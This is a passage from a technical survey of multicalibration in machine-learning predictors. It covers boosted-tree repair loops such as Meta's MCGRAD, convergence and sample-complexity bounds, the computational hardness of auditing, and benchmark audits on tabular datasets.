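| Commuting time | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.032 |

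The single fit did best on five tasks and practically tied on the sixth. Its lead on the income threshold task is well within the variation between repeated runs. It also matched or beat the older algorithms on multicalibration error in most cases, even though they were tuned separately for each grid and it was not tuned at all. The exception was commuting time, where the original linear model already had a low error and no method improved on it much.

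Some of the starting models were easy to improve. The income classifier was a linear support vector machine, which is not designed to output probabilities. The skin-lesion network was trained on images from one hospital collection, while the correction and the test used images from another. Part of the gain on those two tasks probably comes from ordinary recalibration and fresh data.

This method comes closer than the others in this section to getting multicalibration from one training run. A user can call the library once on held-out data, then call it again to check whether the loss still falls. But if the second call lowers the loss on fresh cases, the user would naturally keep its result, and the method becomes a loop of training runs.

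### Repeating the fit at Meta

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe such a loop, which Meta runs on hundreds of production models. Their experience was that engineers often could not say which groups to protect. The method therefore asks only for a list of features, such as age and country, and leaves it to the trees to find groups in them. It minimizes cross-entropy as follows:

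1. Set aside part of the data for validation.
2. Fit boosted trees to the labels, starting from the current log-odds, with the features and the current prediction as inputs.
3. Multiply all the log-odds by one constant, chosen to minimize the training loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the validation loss stops falling, and note the number of rounds before that point.
5. Run that many rounds again on all the data.

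Boosted trees usually take small steps, which leaves the log-odds a little too close to zero. The constant in step 3 corrects this by multiplying the log-odds up by a few percent. Without it, the next round of trees would use many splits only to approximate that multiplication.

Step 4 guards against harm. If the first round raises the validation loss, the method returns the original model unchanged.

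The extra column lets a tree split on the prediction. If the training sample happens to contain no positive labels among the people with the very lowest predictions, the tree will isolate these people and push their predictions towards zero. A minimum number of cases per leaf does little to prevent this, because there may be thousands of such people. As a further safeguard, Tax and colleagues require the sum of f(x)(1 − f(x)) over each leaf to be at least 20. This takes 80 cases at a prediction of 0.5, about 2,000 at 0.01, and about 20,000 at 0.001.

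This rule made little difference on most of the benchmark datasets. On the largest, with 3.2 million census records on employment, restoring LightGBM's default minimum of 0.001 caused early stopping to end the run after two rounds instead of ten, and the multicalibration error was about four times as high.

### What the benchmarks compare

Tax and colleagues tested the method on 11 public datasets, starting each time from a logistic regression. They measured the largest accumulated error over any range of predictions in any group, in units of the sampling noise expected from a calibrated predictor. For groups that a program generated from all the features, their method lowered this error by 56% on average, compared with 12% for Jin and colleagues' single fit and 1% for the original 2018 algorithm. The averages were much closer for a short list of named groups, at 54% for their method, 51%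 for the single fit and 36% for the 2018 algorithm.

Much of the contrast on generated groups comes from the inputs. The older methods received only the named groups, while the new one received every feature. Tax and colleagues also ran a version on group features alone, and it separates the two effects quite well:

| Method | Employment, named groups | Employment, generated groups | Health insurance, named groups | Health insurance, generated groups |
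|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 45.5 | 87.3 | 38.3 | 45.3 |
| One tree fit, named groups | 12.7 | 52.0 | 7.5 | 27.4 |
| Repeated fits, group features | 3.4 | 48.0 | 3.2 | 27.9 |
| Repeated fits, all features | 4.8 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 |

With similar inputs, the repeated fits do clearly better than the single fit on the named groups and about as well on the generated ones. Adding the other features removes most of the remaining error on the generated groups. The two methods used different tree settings, so the number of rounds may not explain the whole difference on the named groups.

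Stopping after one round more than doubled the multicalibration error on six of the 11 datasets and worsened the cross-entropy by roughly 2% or more on eight. On the nationwide income prediction task, for example, the cross-entropy was 0.471 for the logistic regression, 0.423 after one round and 0.392 after the full run of 35 rounds.

Later rounds lowered the loss a good deal, but this does not necessarily contradict loss saturation. Each round in this method is small by design, with 94 trees of five leaves and a step size of 0.029, and it stops well short of the best sum of trees. A longer first round would therefore have produced some of the later gain through ordinary boosting. Tax and colleagues do not report a single long fit with the same total number of trees, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from updating the prediction column.

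### Results in production

Meta tested the method on 27 live models, all of them boosted trees that already had Platt scaling. In A/B tests, which send real traffic at random to one of two versions, the new version did significantly better on 24 of the 27, and Meta promoted it. On a second platform the team evaluated about 120 models with and without the correction:

| Change with the correction | First period, 120 models | Second period, 65 models |
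|---|---|---|
| Models with lower cross-entropy | 88.7% | 80.3% |
| Median change in cross-entropy | −1.4% | −0.9% |
| Change at the 90th percentile (near the worst) | +0.02% | +1.75% |
| Models with lower ECE | 86% | 86% |

The typical gain is modest, and early stopping did not keep every model from getting worse. In the second period, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth of models. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the bad cases from the first period and traced most of them to mistakes in the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. Early stopping can't detect these mistakes because the validation cases come from the training data. They list drift after deployment as a limitation for the same reason.

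These production figures measure accuracy and calibration over the whole population, but not calibration within groups. They are good evidence that the procedure is safe and often beneficial, but only indirect evidence that the deployed models are multicalibrated.

From an engineering standpoint, this goes a long way towards making multicalibration part of normal training. The default settings need no tuning, and the correction takes about 20 microseconds per prediction regardless of the number of groups, because the method doesn't take a list of groups as input. With 1,000 groups, the single tree fit took about 1,300 microseconds per prediction and the 2018 algorithm took about 5,000.

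### A loop with no fixed objective

Haimovich and colleagues explain that although every round of this loop minimizes the same training loss, the loop as a whole does not minimize it over one large class, because the functions searched change from round to round. Round t searches the functions formed by adding to the current predictor any combination of trees that take the current predictions as an input. When the predictions change, a split on the prediction can separate different sets of people, so the next round searches different functions. Theorems about gradient boosting therefore apply within a round but not to the sequence of rounds.

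If every round reaches its exact minimum, a round leaves a predictor unchanged exactly when the predictor is multicalibrated on the training data for the auditors the trees can express. The goal is to reach such a predictor, and there may be many, with different losses. The constant 0.4 for the hospital's patients was one, if the trees can use only the two groups.

How far a predictor is from such a point shows up in how much the next round changes it. For squared loss and a full step, the bias that any one auditor finds is at most

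(root-mean-square change in the next round) + √s

where s is how far the round's fit ends above its minimum. In the two-group example, the second round changes every prediction by 0.05, and the sign pattern of the errors is an auditor with a bias of exactly 0.05.

The √s term puts a floor under the guarantee that running more rounds does not lower. If the software's fit always ends 0.0001 above the minimum, the guarantee never gets below 0.01, even after the predictions have settled. Using more trees per round lowers this floor.

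The changes in the predictions must become small because each one lowers the squared loss, which cannot fall below zero. With exact fits and full steps, each round lowers the loss by the mean squared change in the predictions. This gives the 1/√T rate mentioned earlier, which applies to the best round rather than the last one.

The faster rate for squared loss requires corrections that vary gradually with the prediction. Trees violate that condition because a tiny change in someone's prediction can move them across a threshold into another leaf. In experiments on five datasets, Haimovich and colleagues nevertheless saw the changes shrink roughly geometrically, with a slower tail on two of the datasets. They suggest that a large ensemble averages over so many thresholds that it behaves almost smoothly, but have not proved this.

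Early stopping was needed because the test multicalibration error typically fell at first and then rose, by up to about a third on the smaller datasets. The error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and at around round six on the two with more than 20,000. Shrinking the predictions slightly in the early rounds delayed the overfitting but did not lower the minimum error.

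A theorem for cross-entropy also suggests increasing the number of rounds in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data justifies about twice as many rounds. The theorem assumes smooth corrections and exact fits, so it does not strictly cover trees. Five datasets are also too few to confirm the rate.

Haimovich and colleagues supply the convergence argument that the deployed method lacked. However, the loop still differs from standard training because it has no overall minimum to reach.

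### What each round must be able to express

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon give a different guarantee, based on which corrections a round must have available. Their loop stops once a round lowers the squared loss by less than a set amount, which is α if the fits are exact. If a round fails to improve a predictor by that amount, the predictor's bias is at most √α for every auditor whose correction the round could have made. This bound holds for the population as long as the fits are near-optimal there.

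Richer corrections give stronger conditions. Take auditors b(x) between −1 and 1, and round the final predictions to K equal bins. The last column below assumes exact fits, K = 20 and, in the last row, 10 intervals for the values of b:

| Corrections a round can make | Guarantee | Bound on the error | Most rounds for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a multiple of b(x) | Multiaccuracy | √α | 100 |
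| The same, only in one bin of predictions | Multicalibration | K√α + 1/K | 160,000 |
| The same in all bins at once, with a separate sign in each | Multicalibration | √α + 1/K | 400 |
| Add a constant where b(x) lies in one interval and the prediction in one bin | Level-set multicalibration | 10K√α + 1/K | 16,000,000 |

The second and third rows have the same error guarantee, but their bounds on the number of rounds differ by a factor of 400. If each round can correct only one bin, the procedure may stop while every bin still has a bias just too small to justify another round, and these 20 biases add up. If each round corrects all the bins together, the decision to continue depends on the total bias.

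Boosted trees do well by this standard. By the result of Jin and colleagues, a sum of trees that each split once on the prediction and once on a group can add a different multiple of the group's indicator at every predicted value. These multiples can have any pattern of signs, so for group auditors, fitting a full ensemble in each round falls under the third row.

Level-set multicalibration matters when b is a score rather than a group. Suppose a second hospital has its own risk score. The condition requires the first hospital's predictions to be right on average among patients it scores at about 0.6 and the second hospital scores at about 0.3, and likewise for every other pair of scores. Trees can make these corrections if the second score is one of their inputs.

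### Why the final predictor needs rounding

None of these loops rounds its predictions between iterations, but the guarantee in the table applies to a rounded version of the last predictor. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon show that this final rounding is necessary. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and divide that range into extremely narrow strips. Away from the ends of the range, the true probability alternates between x + 0.1 and x − 0.1 from one strip to the next.

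If each round fits a linear correction on some range of predictions, the result is a function with a limited number of straight pieces, which cannot follow the strips and ends up very close to f(x) = x. Nearly every predicted value then comes from a single x, where the true probability is about 0.1 higher or lower than the prediction. However many rounds we run, the ECE stays on the order of 0.1 if the strips are narrow enough. Rounding the predictions to bins of width 0.1 puts thousands of strips in each bin, so their errors cancel and the ECE almost disappears.

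ECE is unstable in this example, as it was for the rain forecasts of 50.01% and 49.99%. This is a reason to round predictions before reporting ECE or relying on level sets.

Rounding once at the end, rather than in every round, lets the user try several grids on the finished predictor without retraining it, as Jin and colleagues did with grids of 10 to 100 values. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon caution that this does not remove the drawbacks of discretization. A fine final grid requires a learner that can make corrections in narrow ranges of predictions, and such a learner needs more data to avoid fitting noise.

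Their theorem comes closest to a general method for turning standard training into multicalibration, because it applies to any learner that has the right corrections available and nearly minimizes squared loss in each round. The second condition is hard to guarantee in practice, because boosted-tree programs choose their splits greedily and give no bound on how far their loss ends up above the minimum.

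## What learning and checking cost in data and computation

Most guarantees for repair loops bound the number of rounds and assume that each round's fit is nearly optimal for the whole population. In practice, each fit uses a limited number of labelled cases, and a large collection of auditors is hard to search. Several 2026 papers work out how many cases multicalibration needs and how much of the search ordinary training programs can do.

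In this section, a predictor's error is the sum of its absolute biases over its level sets, for the auditor in the class that makes this sum largest. The sample size for learning is the number of cases needed to guarantee, for any distribution, an error of at most ε on the population with probability at least two thirds. The figures below ignore constants and logarithmic factors in 1/ε, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a study.

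### Why the cost is about 1/ε³

Calibration alone takes little data. We can predict the overall rate for everyone, and estimating one rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases, or 400 at ε = 0.05. For multicalibration over a few groups, we can predict the observed rate in each cell, as in the hospital's eight-cell model. This takes about N/ε² cases for N cells. Twenty overlapping groups could form 2^20 cells, or about a million, which would take about 400 million cases at the same ε.

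A better method for long lists has to balance rounding error against noise. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes this trade-off for forecasts made one at a time. Rounding predictions to m values adds an error of about 1/m. If n cases are spread evenly across those values, each level set holds n/m cases, so its observed rate is off by about √(m/n). Keeping both errors near ε takes about 1/ε values and 1/ε³ cases. At ε = 0.05, that is 20 values with 400 cases each, or 8,000 cases in total.

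*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that about 1/ε³ cases are enough for finite classes, and that no method can do substantially better once the number of groups grows even slowly with 1/ε. The second claim is harder to prove because a multicalibrated predictor can sometimes be very coarse, like the constant 0.4 for the hospital. The proof therefore constructs a problem where coarse predictors fail. It uses a sequence of about 1/ε equally common inputs whose true probabilities rise along the sequence, with each probability shifted up or down by a hidden amount of order ε.

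Because the probabilities rise, any predicted value is too high for inputs before some point and too low for those after it. An auditor equal to 1 before that point and −1 after it would therefore detect every error at that value. A small collection of groups can approximate all such auditors, so a predictor multicalibrated for those groups must be close to the true probabilities, and the hidden shifts can be recovered from it. There are about 1/ε shifts, and detecting each one takes about 1/ε² cases.

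The number of groups matters much less. The method in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) needs about 1/ε³ + log|G|/ε² cases for a collection G of groups. At ε = 0.05, the first term is 8,000 cases, and a million groups add only about 5,500. Predicting several linked quantities together, such as a mean and a variance, takes more cases. For k quantities, *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives an upper bound that grows as 1/ε^(k+2).

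The guarantees for earlier boosting methods are far weaker. Converted to the same measure, they require about 1/ε⁷ cases for the original 2018 algorithm, 1/ε⁸ for the method in the low-degree paper, and 1/ε¹⁰ for level-set boosting. At ε = 0.05, the last figure is about ten trillion. Part of the gap comes from the conversion, because the guarantee for level-set boosting needs about 1/α⁵ cases for an average squared error of α, and α has to be ε² to ensure an absolute sum of ε. These figures are upper bounds. Nobody has shown that level-set boosting needs so much data, and it improved calibration with 400,000 census records.

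### Learning from one case at a time

The methods that reach 1/ε³ come from online learning, where a forecaster predicts each outcome before seeing it. To turn an online forecaster into a predictor for new cases, we can proceed as follows:

1. Take the cases one at a time. Before looking at the label of case t, use the earlier cases to build a rule that gives every input a probability distribution over the grid of predictions.
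2. Apply the rule to case t, look at the label, and update a record of each auditor's bias at each grid value.
3. Keep all n rules. To score a new patient, pick one of the rules at random and draw a prediction from it.

For a given input, a rule can look for two neighbouring grid values where past predictions appear to have been too low at the lower value and too high at the upper one. It then randomizes between them so that the two tendencies cancel, and the recorded biases hardly grow whatever the label is. These biases also carry over to the population, because case t was not used to build rule t and is therefore a fair test of it.

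The result is a randomized predictor, and removing the randomness can destroy the calibration. Noarov and Roth give an example with two equally common inputs, where the label is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second.

| Predictor | First input | Second input | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 1/3 with probability 2/3, otherwise 2/3 | 2/3 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1/3 | 0 |
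| One fixed draw, same value for both | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Average of the random predictions | 4/9 | 5/9 | 4/9 |

The randomized predictor assigns 1/3 to a mix of the two inputs in the right proportion, so exactly a third of those cases have label 1. Fixing the random draws or averaging them changes that proportion.

Minimizing a loss never has this problem, because the expected loss of a random choice among predictors is the average of their expected losses, so at least one of them does as well as the random choice. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) contrasts this with calibrated multiaccuracy, where randomness does save data. With a small class of auditors, randomized predictors need about 1/ε^2.5 cases and deterministic ones about 1/ε^2.67. At ε = 0.05, that is roughly 1,800 and 2,900 cases, compared with 8,000 for multicalibration. The savings disappear as the logarithm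 of the number of auditors approaches 1/ε.

Noarov and Roth show that learning a deterministic multicalibrated predictor takes no more data than learning a randomized one, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier guarantee for deterministic predictors required about 1/ε⁶ samples. The improvement matters in practice because a randomized predictor can give two identical patients different scores, which few hospitals would accept.

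If no input is common, we can toss the coins in advance, because the effects of many small choices average out. If an input is very common, we can estimate its rate directly. With 1/ε³ cases, neither method works for inputs that each make up between about ε³ and ε of the population (0.01% to 5% at ε = 0.05). For these, Noarov and Roth compute a confidence interval for each input's rate and allow only predictions in or near it. Inputs that appear more often have narrower intervals, so fixing their coin tosses does less harm.

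### Reaching the auditors only through training

These methods keep a record for every auditor, which is feasible for a million groups but not for all linear rules on 99 features. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, asks what happens if the algorithm can reach the auditors only by calling a training program. The auditors in this model take the values 1 and −1. A weighted ERM oracle receives inputs x₁, …, x_k with weights u₁, …, u_k, which may be negative, and returns an auditor h that maximizes

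Σ u_i · h(x_i)

This is the same as training a classifier, with the sign of u_i as the label and its absolute value as the weight of the case. The best h has the smallest total weight of mistakes, so every call is an ordinary loss minimization over the auditor class. The size of the class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For linear rules on 99 features, d is 100.

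Okoroafor's algorithm uses about d/ε³ cases and d/ε⁶ calls to the oracle. The main obstacle is that the error is a sum of absolute biases, whereas the oracle maximizes a plain weighted sum. If we knew the sign of the bias at each predicted value, we could multiply the residuals by those signs and make one call. But 21 predicted values allow about two million sign patterns, so the algorithm instead uses 64 fixed patterns, taken from the rows of a matrix with orthogonal columns. For any set of 21 biases, at least one of these patterns captures at least 1/√21 of the absolute sum.

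Each pattern has its own online learner, which adds random noise to the weights from earlier cases and calls the oracle. Using so few patterns increases part of the error by a factor of about √(1/ε), and offsetting this requires 1/ε times as many cases. This is why d is multiplied by 1/ε³ here and only by 1/ε² in methods that list the auditors.

For d between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε, Okoroafor proves that any learner limited to a polynomial number of calls to the oracle needs about d/ε³ cases. The proof uses a class in which a few informative auditors are hidden among exponentially many random ones. Unless a query already reflects the hidden pattern in the outcomes, some random auditor scores at least as well as every informative one, and the oracle returns the random one. The learner must therefore find the pattern from the labels alone. The bound applies to learners that treat the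 training program as a black box, but a learner that knows how its auditors are built could do better.

### Many minimizations, each depending on the last

Okoroafor's algorithm reduces multicalibration to a sequence of ordinary training runs. As in level-set boosting, each run depends on the results of earlier ones, and the final predictor generally lies outside the class that the runs search.

The lower bound concerns the amount of data, so these results do not rule out achieving multicalibration with a single minimization. It is still open whether such a minimization can be both efficient and guaranteed to work for rich collections of groups.

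Collecting more data does not ensure that minimizing one loss over a fixed class will give multicalibration. With enough cases, every model in the class has nearly the same multicalibration error on the sample as on the population. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that every model in the class can still have a large error. A larger sample lets us measure a model's error more precisely, but correcting it requires a different class or a repair to the model.

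### A comparison at ε = 0.05

Omniprediction, in which one predictor serves many losses, takes only about 1/ε² cases, times a measure of complexity. Multicalibration takes more, about 1/ε³, because it requires passing many more tests. Noarov and Roth show that about log(number of tests)/ε² cases are enough to pass any finite list of tests for bias. For multicalibration, each auditor combined with each sign pattern over the predicted values is a separate test. There are about 2^(1/ε) sign patterns, and the logarithm of that number is of order 1/ε, which raises the total to about 1/ε³. Omniprediction needs a test only for each threshold on the prediction, and for auditors derived from the losses and the benchmark functions. There are only about 1/ε thresholds, and the logarithm of that number is small.

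The table below uses ε = 0.05 and d = 100, with d in place of log|G| for methods designed for finite classes. For omniprediction, it assumes that the derived auditors also have complexity 100.

| Goal and method | Cases, up to constants | At ε = 0.05, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction | d/ε² | 40,000 |
| Multicalibration, listing the auditors | 1/ε³ + d/ε² | 48,000 |
| Multicalibration, ERM calls only | d/ε³ | 800,000 |
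| Swap multicalibration, ERM calls only | d/ε⁴ | 16 million |
| Multicalibration, 2018 boosting algorithm | d/ε⁷ | 128 billion |
| Multicalibration, level-set boosting | d/ε¹⁰ | 1,000 trillion |

Using only ERM calls takes about 17 times as many cases as listing the auditors, but listing them is infeasible for a class this large. The calls also take a lot of computation, since d/ε⁶ comes to 6.4 billion. The finished predictor evaluates about 8,000 auditors to score one person. Okoroafor's result is therefore better read as showing the limits of the approach than as a replacement for boosted trees, which need at most a few dozen fits but lack a comparable guarantee.

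### When checking is harder than learning

A regulator or customer may want to check a model that someone else trained. This is simple if the groups are listed, because we can compute the error for each one. Checking becomes difficult when the class of auditors is too large to list.

Okoroafor shows that about (d + m)/ε² cases are enough to estimate the error of a predictor with m values to within ε. The obstacle is the computation needed to find the worst auditor. We have to choose the auditor and the sign at each predicted value together, and trying every sign pattern takes 2^m ERM calls. Okoroafor proves that no efficient algorithm can approximate the error to within a factor close to 1 for every predictor and class, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm. This is true even for classes where one ERM call takes time proportional to the number of inputs.

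The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two sets so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each vertex becomes a predicted value, and each edge becomes three inputs. Choosing a sign for every predicted value corresponds to dividing the vertices, and the error the best auditor detects depends on the number of edges between the two sets. An accurate estimate of the multicalibration error would therefore give an accurate estimate of the maximum number of these edges, and computing that estimate is NP-hard.

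For these same classes, Okoroafor's algorithm learns a multicalibrated predictor efficiently. Learning can be easier than auditing because the learner chooses its own predictions and keeps the biases small as it goes, while an auditor has to check whatever predictor it receives.

Swap multicalibration reverses the difficulty. Each predicted value has its own worst auditor, so two ERM calls per value find the largest positive and negative biases, and we add up the results. With m = 20, d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the options compare as follows:

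| What we estimate | Cases | ERM calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error, trying all sign patterns | 48,000 | About 1 million |
| Ordinary error, to within a factor of about 4.5 | 40,000 | 64 |
| Swap error | 800,000 | 40 |

The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a small swap error guarantees a small ordinary error. But the swap error can be up to m times as large, which makes a large value harder to interpret. Okoroafor gives an example with m values where the swap error is 0.25 and the ordinary error is only 0.25/m. The exhaustive search is more feasible in practice than the theorem suggests. An audit that puts the predictions in ten bins needs only 1,024 calls.

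*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that, even without groups, it is NP-hard to compute how far a predictor is from the nearest calibrated one. Exhibiting a nearby calibrated predictor proves that the distance is small, but there seems to be no comparable short proof that it is large. Smooth calibration error avoids this problem because a linear program can compute it.

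### Auditing a model by predicting its loss

Another way to look for violations is to train a second model to predict the first one's loss. The first model's prediction p already implies an estimate of its squared loss, p(1 − p), which would be the expected loss if p were the true probability. For a prediction of 0.3, the estimate is 0.21. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that predicting the loss more accurately than this estimate is essentially equivalent to finding a multicalibration violation.

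The proof starts from an identity for squared loss:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The left side is the error of the self-estimate, and the right side is the ordinary residual multiplied by a function of the prediction. Let δ(x, p) be the loss model's estimate minus the self-estimate. If the loss model predicts the loss with a mean squared error lower than the self-estimate's by A, then δ correlates with the left side, and the auditor δ(x, p)(1 − 2p) finds a bias of at least A/2. Conversely, if an auditor of this form finds a bias of β, adding βδ to the self-estimate lowers its mean squared error by at least β².

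In the example with a test result a and a group g, the additive regression predicted 0.3 or 0.7 and gave g no weight, so its self-estimate is 0.21 for everyone. But its actual expected loss is 0.25 for members of the group and 0.17 for everyone else. A loss model that uses only g captures this difference and lowers the mean squared error by 0.04² = 0.0016. Here δ is 0.04 inside the group and −0.04 outside it, while 1 − 2p is 0.4 at a prediction of 0.3 and −0.4 at 0.7. Their product has the same signs as the predictor's errors. Rescaled to 1 and −1, the product is the auditor that revealed a bias of 0.1.

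Auditing by loss prediction takes one regression, which standard software can run with the inputs and the prediction as features. The hardness results still apply, because predicting the loss well is as hard as finding the violation. If the regression shows no advantage, the predictor may be multicalibrated or the regression may be too weak. The method also misses violations where the prediction p is 0.5, because 1 − 2p is zero there. A constant prediction of 0.5 has a squared loss of exactly 0.25 whatever the outcome, so its loss is perfectly predictable even if the event never occurs. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses with different blind spots.

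The result also applies to networks with a second output trained to predict their own loss. If, at the end of training, that output predicts the loss clearly better than the self-estimate does, the main output still has a correctable bias. A user with extra information, such as a hospital with doctors' notes the developer never saw, may find such an advantage even when the developer could not.

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public datasets, one on credit default and one on bank marketing, with six kinds of model and four kinds of loss predictor. The loss predictors' advantage was larger for models with a higher calibration error in their worst group. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the loss predictor that the team examined by group had almost no advantage, even within individual groups.

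## What audits of trained models have found

Audits published since 2024 suggest that plain training often calibrates models well enough for a few large groups in tabular data. It does worse on images and text, and perhaps on small groups. Errors on small groups are hard to measure because a group of a hundred people can look badly miscalibrated by chance.

### How to run an audit

Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, set out a procedure for clinical models that suits most others too:

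1. Fix the groups before looking at the audit outcomes. If nobody knows which groups matter, search for them in separate data. Modenesi and colleagues use 30% of their cases to find sets of people whose features predict the outcome in similar ways, and another 30% to test the model on those sets.
2. Set a minimum group size in advance. They test a group only if it has at least 100 audit cases and the predictions imply at least 10 events and 10 non-events. They list smaller groups as untested.
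3. Report the error in each group, including the worst, with the group's size and a confidence interval.
4. Widen the intervals to allow for the number of groups. With 20 groups and ordinary 95% intervals, a perfectly calibrated model will produce one false alarm on average.
5. Allow for related cases. Patients from one hospital resemble each other, so 1,000 patients from four hospitals provide much less evidence than 1,000 from forty.

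The last step is hard to get right. In simulations with 150 units of correlated cases, the procedure raised a false alarm in 9.1% of runs where the model had no error, above the 5% target. The procedure tests only for multiaccuracy. A multicalibration audit needs more data because it must also split each group by prediction.

### How chance makes small groups look miscalibrated

If a perfect predictor's predictions for a group are spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE on that group will still be above zero, because the observed rate in each bin differs a little from the true rate and ECE averages the absolute differences.

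| Cases in the group | Cases per bin | Average ECE of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Reporting the worst group's ECE makes this problem worse. Among 15 separate groups of 100 people, the highest ECE would typically be about 0.15 even if the predictor were perfectly calibrated.

One remedy is to divide each group's bias by its standard error. Take two groups in which 20% of people have the event. In a group of 100, a bias of 0.10 is 2.5 standard errors. In a group of 10,000, a bias of 0.03 is 7.5 standard errors. With 20 groups, a bias needs to reach about 3 standard errors before we can rule out chance with 95% confidence, so only the larger group's bias is clearly real. But the scaled value doesn't measure harm, because even a tiny bias can be many standard errors in a huge group. An audit should therefore report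 both the bias and its scaled value.

The measured calibration error can also depend on whether it is binned or smoothed. Smoothed ECE (smECE) averages the residuals over nearby predictions, without bins. It differs from the smooth calibration error (smCE) discussed earlier. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) repaired a decision tree that predicts medical visits. Its worst-group error fell from 0.261 to 0.156 when measured with bins, but only from 0.166 to 0.155 when measured with smECE. The two measures nearly agreed on datasets with more than 100,000 cases.

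Details of an audit's code can create an apparent calibration error. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports an audit of deepfake detectors. The audit computed ECE using bins with equal numbers of cases, but recalibration had given many cases identical scores, and the binning code handled these ties badly. Correcting the code cut the measured error of every subgroup by a factor of two to four. None of the remaining gaps between groups was distinguishable from zero, but with only 70 identities in the data, the audit could not have detected gaps of that size.

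The usual multicalibration error gives little weight to small groups, so *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* also reports the highest expected calibration error (ECE) within any single group.

### Every imperfect predictor fails for some group

An audit has to state which groups it checks, because no realistic predictor is calibrated on every possible group. Hansen and colleagues give the example of the cases that a model gets wrong. Among those where the event doesn't happen, every prediction is above 0.5 but the observed rate is zero.

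Even the true probabilities are miscalibrated on a group defined by the outcome. If 1,000 patients each have a 20% risk of returning to hospital, about 200 will return. Among those 200, the prediction is 20% and the observed rate is 100%. Nobody could have picked them out from their records, so this miscalibration is not a fault in the predictor.

If group membership can depend only on x, then f* passes, but every other predictor still fails. The inputs where such a predictor is too low form one group, the inputs where it is too high form another, and it must be biased on at least one of them. These groups can be as complex as the model itself, so calling a model "multicalibrated" means little without describing the auditors.

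Some tests search for miscalibrated groups without a predefined list of groups. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a study of skin cancer detection, describes a cumulative-sum test that checks all the subgroups in the audit data at once. It also notes that other methods typically need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases for their guarantees to hold. Even a search this broad can detect only patterns that stand out from the noise, so a model that passes may still be miscalibrated for some small groups.

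### A comparison on nine datasets

Hansen and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether plain training is enough for multicalibration. They used five tabular, two image and two text datasets, each with roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Most groups were simple, such as "seniors", "Black women" or "comments that mention Muslims", and every group made up at least 0.5% of its dataset.

They compared plain training with three standard recalibration methods and two kinds of multicalibration repair: the original 2018 algorithm and a family of newer algorithms that treat the problem as a game between a learner, who chooses predictions, and an opponent, who looks for biased groups. Plain training could use all the training data, while the other methods had to hold some back for the correction. Someone with a fixed amount of data faces the same choice. They ran the repair algorithms more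 than 45,000 times.

The tabular tasks were to predict whether a Californian earns over $50,000, whether a bank's customer accepts an offer, whether a borrower defaults, whether a lender accepts a mortgage application, and whether a household makes at least ten medical visits. The table gives the smECE of plain training in the worst group, averaged over five splits of the data:

| Model | Income | Bank offer | Default | Mortgage | Medical visits |
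|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.058 | 0.046 | 0.061 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
| Random forest | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| Logistic regression | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| Decision tree | 0.059 | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.055 | 0.166 |
| Support vector machine | 0.135 | 0.106 | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.149 | 0.197 | 0.137 | 0.165 | 0.287 |

The models that were well calibrated overall were also fairly well calibrated in their worst group. The two weakest models, naive Bayes and the support vector machine, have known defects. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent given the label, so it counts overlapping evidence more than once. Hansen and colleagues used the support vector machine's yes-or-no answers as probabilities of 1 and 0, so its overall ECE was its error rate.

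### What repair added on tabular data

The next table shows some of the results after correction, with accuracy in brackets. Isotonic regression is a standard recalibration method that fits the best increasing function from scores to outcomes.

| Model and task | Plain training | 2018 algorithm | Game-based repair | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, income | 0.058 (81.2%) | 0.063 (61.5%) | 0.055 (81.0%) | 0.057 (81.1%) |
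| Small network, medical visits | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| Small network, mortgage | 0.092 (82.4%) | 0.076 (75.4%) | 0.065 (82.9%) | 0.071 (83.1%) |
| Logistic regression, mortgage | 0.101 (82.7%) | 0.040 (83.0%) | 0.076 (83.3%) | 0.087 (83.2%) |
| Support vector machine, default | 0.118 (81.9%) | 0.049 (78.1%) | 0.073 (78.1%) | 0.040 (82.0%) |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |

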